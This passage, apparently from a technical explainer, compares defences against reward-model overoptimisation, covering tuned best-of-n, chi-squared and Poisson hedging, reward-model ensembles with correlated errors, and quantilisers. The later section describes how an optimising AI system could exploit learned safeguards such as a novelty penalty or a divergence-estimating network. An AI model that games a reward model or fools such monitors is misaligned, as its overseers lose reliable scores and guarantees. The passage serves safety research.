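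### Tuning n, hedging and using several evaluators

Much of the gain at n = 512 is available without a penalty. On GSM8K, stopping at the best n would give 79.3% with the reward model alone, compared with 71.5% at n = 512. Finding that n requires a sample of checked answers to the same kind of questions. Tuning n also doesn't change how the evaluator ranks answers, so it can't improve on the best result of plain best-of-n.

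Hedging methods keep n large but don't always take the top answer. Yu and colleagues describe one by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), which chooses among the candidates under a chi-squared limit. Its accuracy doesn't fall as n grows, and it is provably optimal if all that is known about the reward model is that its average squared error is small. In practice it rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it treats all departures from ordinary answers as equally suspect. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) draw the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, which approximates a KL limit. According to Yu and colleagues, this improves little on best-of-n, whose KL divergence is already small unless n is enormous. Yu and colleagues are assessing competing methods, but in the same GSM8K tests, adding either method to the novelty penalty gave results about as stable as the penalty alone.

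Developers can also average several reward models or use the lowest of their scores. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they don't eliminate it. Shared errors explain the limit. If m models have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

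σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models removes 45% of the error variance, and adding more can never remove over half. Disagreement between the models doesn't capture the error they share, so it understates the total error. A correlation of 0.87 would account for the worst understatement that Bakshi and Bose measured. Each extra model also adds to the compute needed for training and scoring.

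Adversarial training works best against kinds of error developers have already found. Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way of fooling a reward model, but that good answers are fairly easy to collect. In image classifiers, adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, and many attacks still worked.

### When the search turns on the safeguard

A safeguard that is itself a learned network also has errors, and a search that found the first evaluator's errors may find these too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when a main system is likely to exploit a helper network. The risk is greatest when the helper supplies the score the main system is trained on, or when the main system understands its own situation. It is lower when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that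 only inspects the system's internal workings. A more capable system, which can use more computation to find an exploit, is also more dangerous.

By this standard, the novelty penalty is open to exploitation because it becomes part of the score. Optimising the adjusted score favours answers that the reward model overrates and the predictor treats as familiar. Best-of-512 finds few of these because it only chooses among the language model's own answers. A gradient search, or reinforcement learning against the adjusted score, could look for them directly. An ensemble has the same weakness wherever all its members make the same error.

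| Remedy | Does the limit on harm hold for any error in the score? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilising | Yes, harm at most 1/q times the reference level | Plans that really come from the trusted distribution |
| Chi-squared limit | Yes, if the error's variance is finite | An accurate value for the divergence |
| Best-of-n with a tuned n | Yes, but only a factor of n | Checked answers, to find the best n |
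| Novelty penalty | No | Errors that occur mainly on unfamiliar answers |
| Ensemble | No | Members that make different mistakes |

The first two limits hold whatever errors the evaluator makes, because their derivations assume nothing about which plans it overrates. An agent can't weaken them by finding a better way to fool its diamond concept. But they can fail in practice if a learned network is used to estimate a quantity in the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues can't calculate the chi-squared divergence exactly in their simulations, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output. A policy that fooled this network would appear closer to the reference policy than it was. They keep retraining the network as the policy changes, which makes it harder to fool but doesn't restore the guarantee.

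A quantiliser that draws its plans directly from the trusted distribution avoids this problem, but someone still has to know how harmful that distribution is. If one in a million of the distribution's plans causes a disaster, testers would need to examine about three million plans to be 95% sure of seeing one that does. With q = 0.001, the quantiliser could then cause a disaster in one decision in a thousand.
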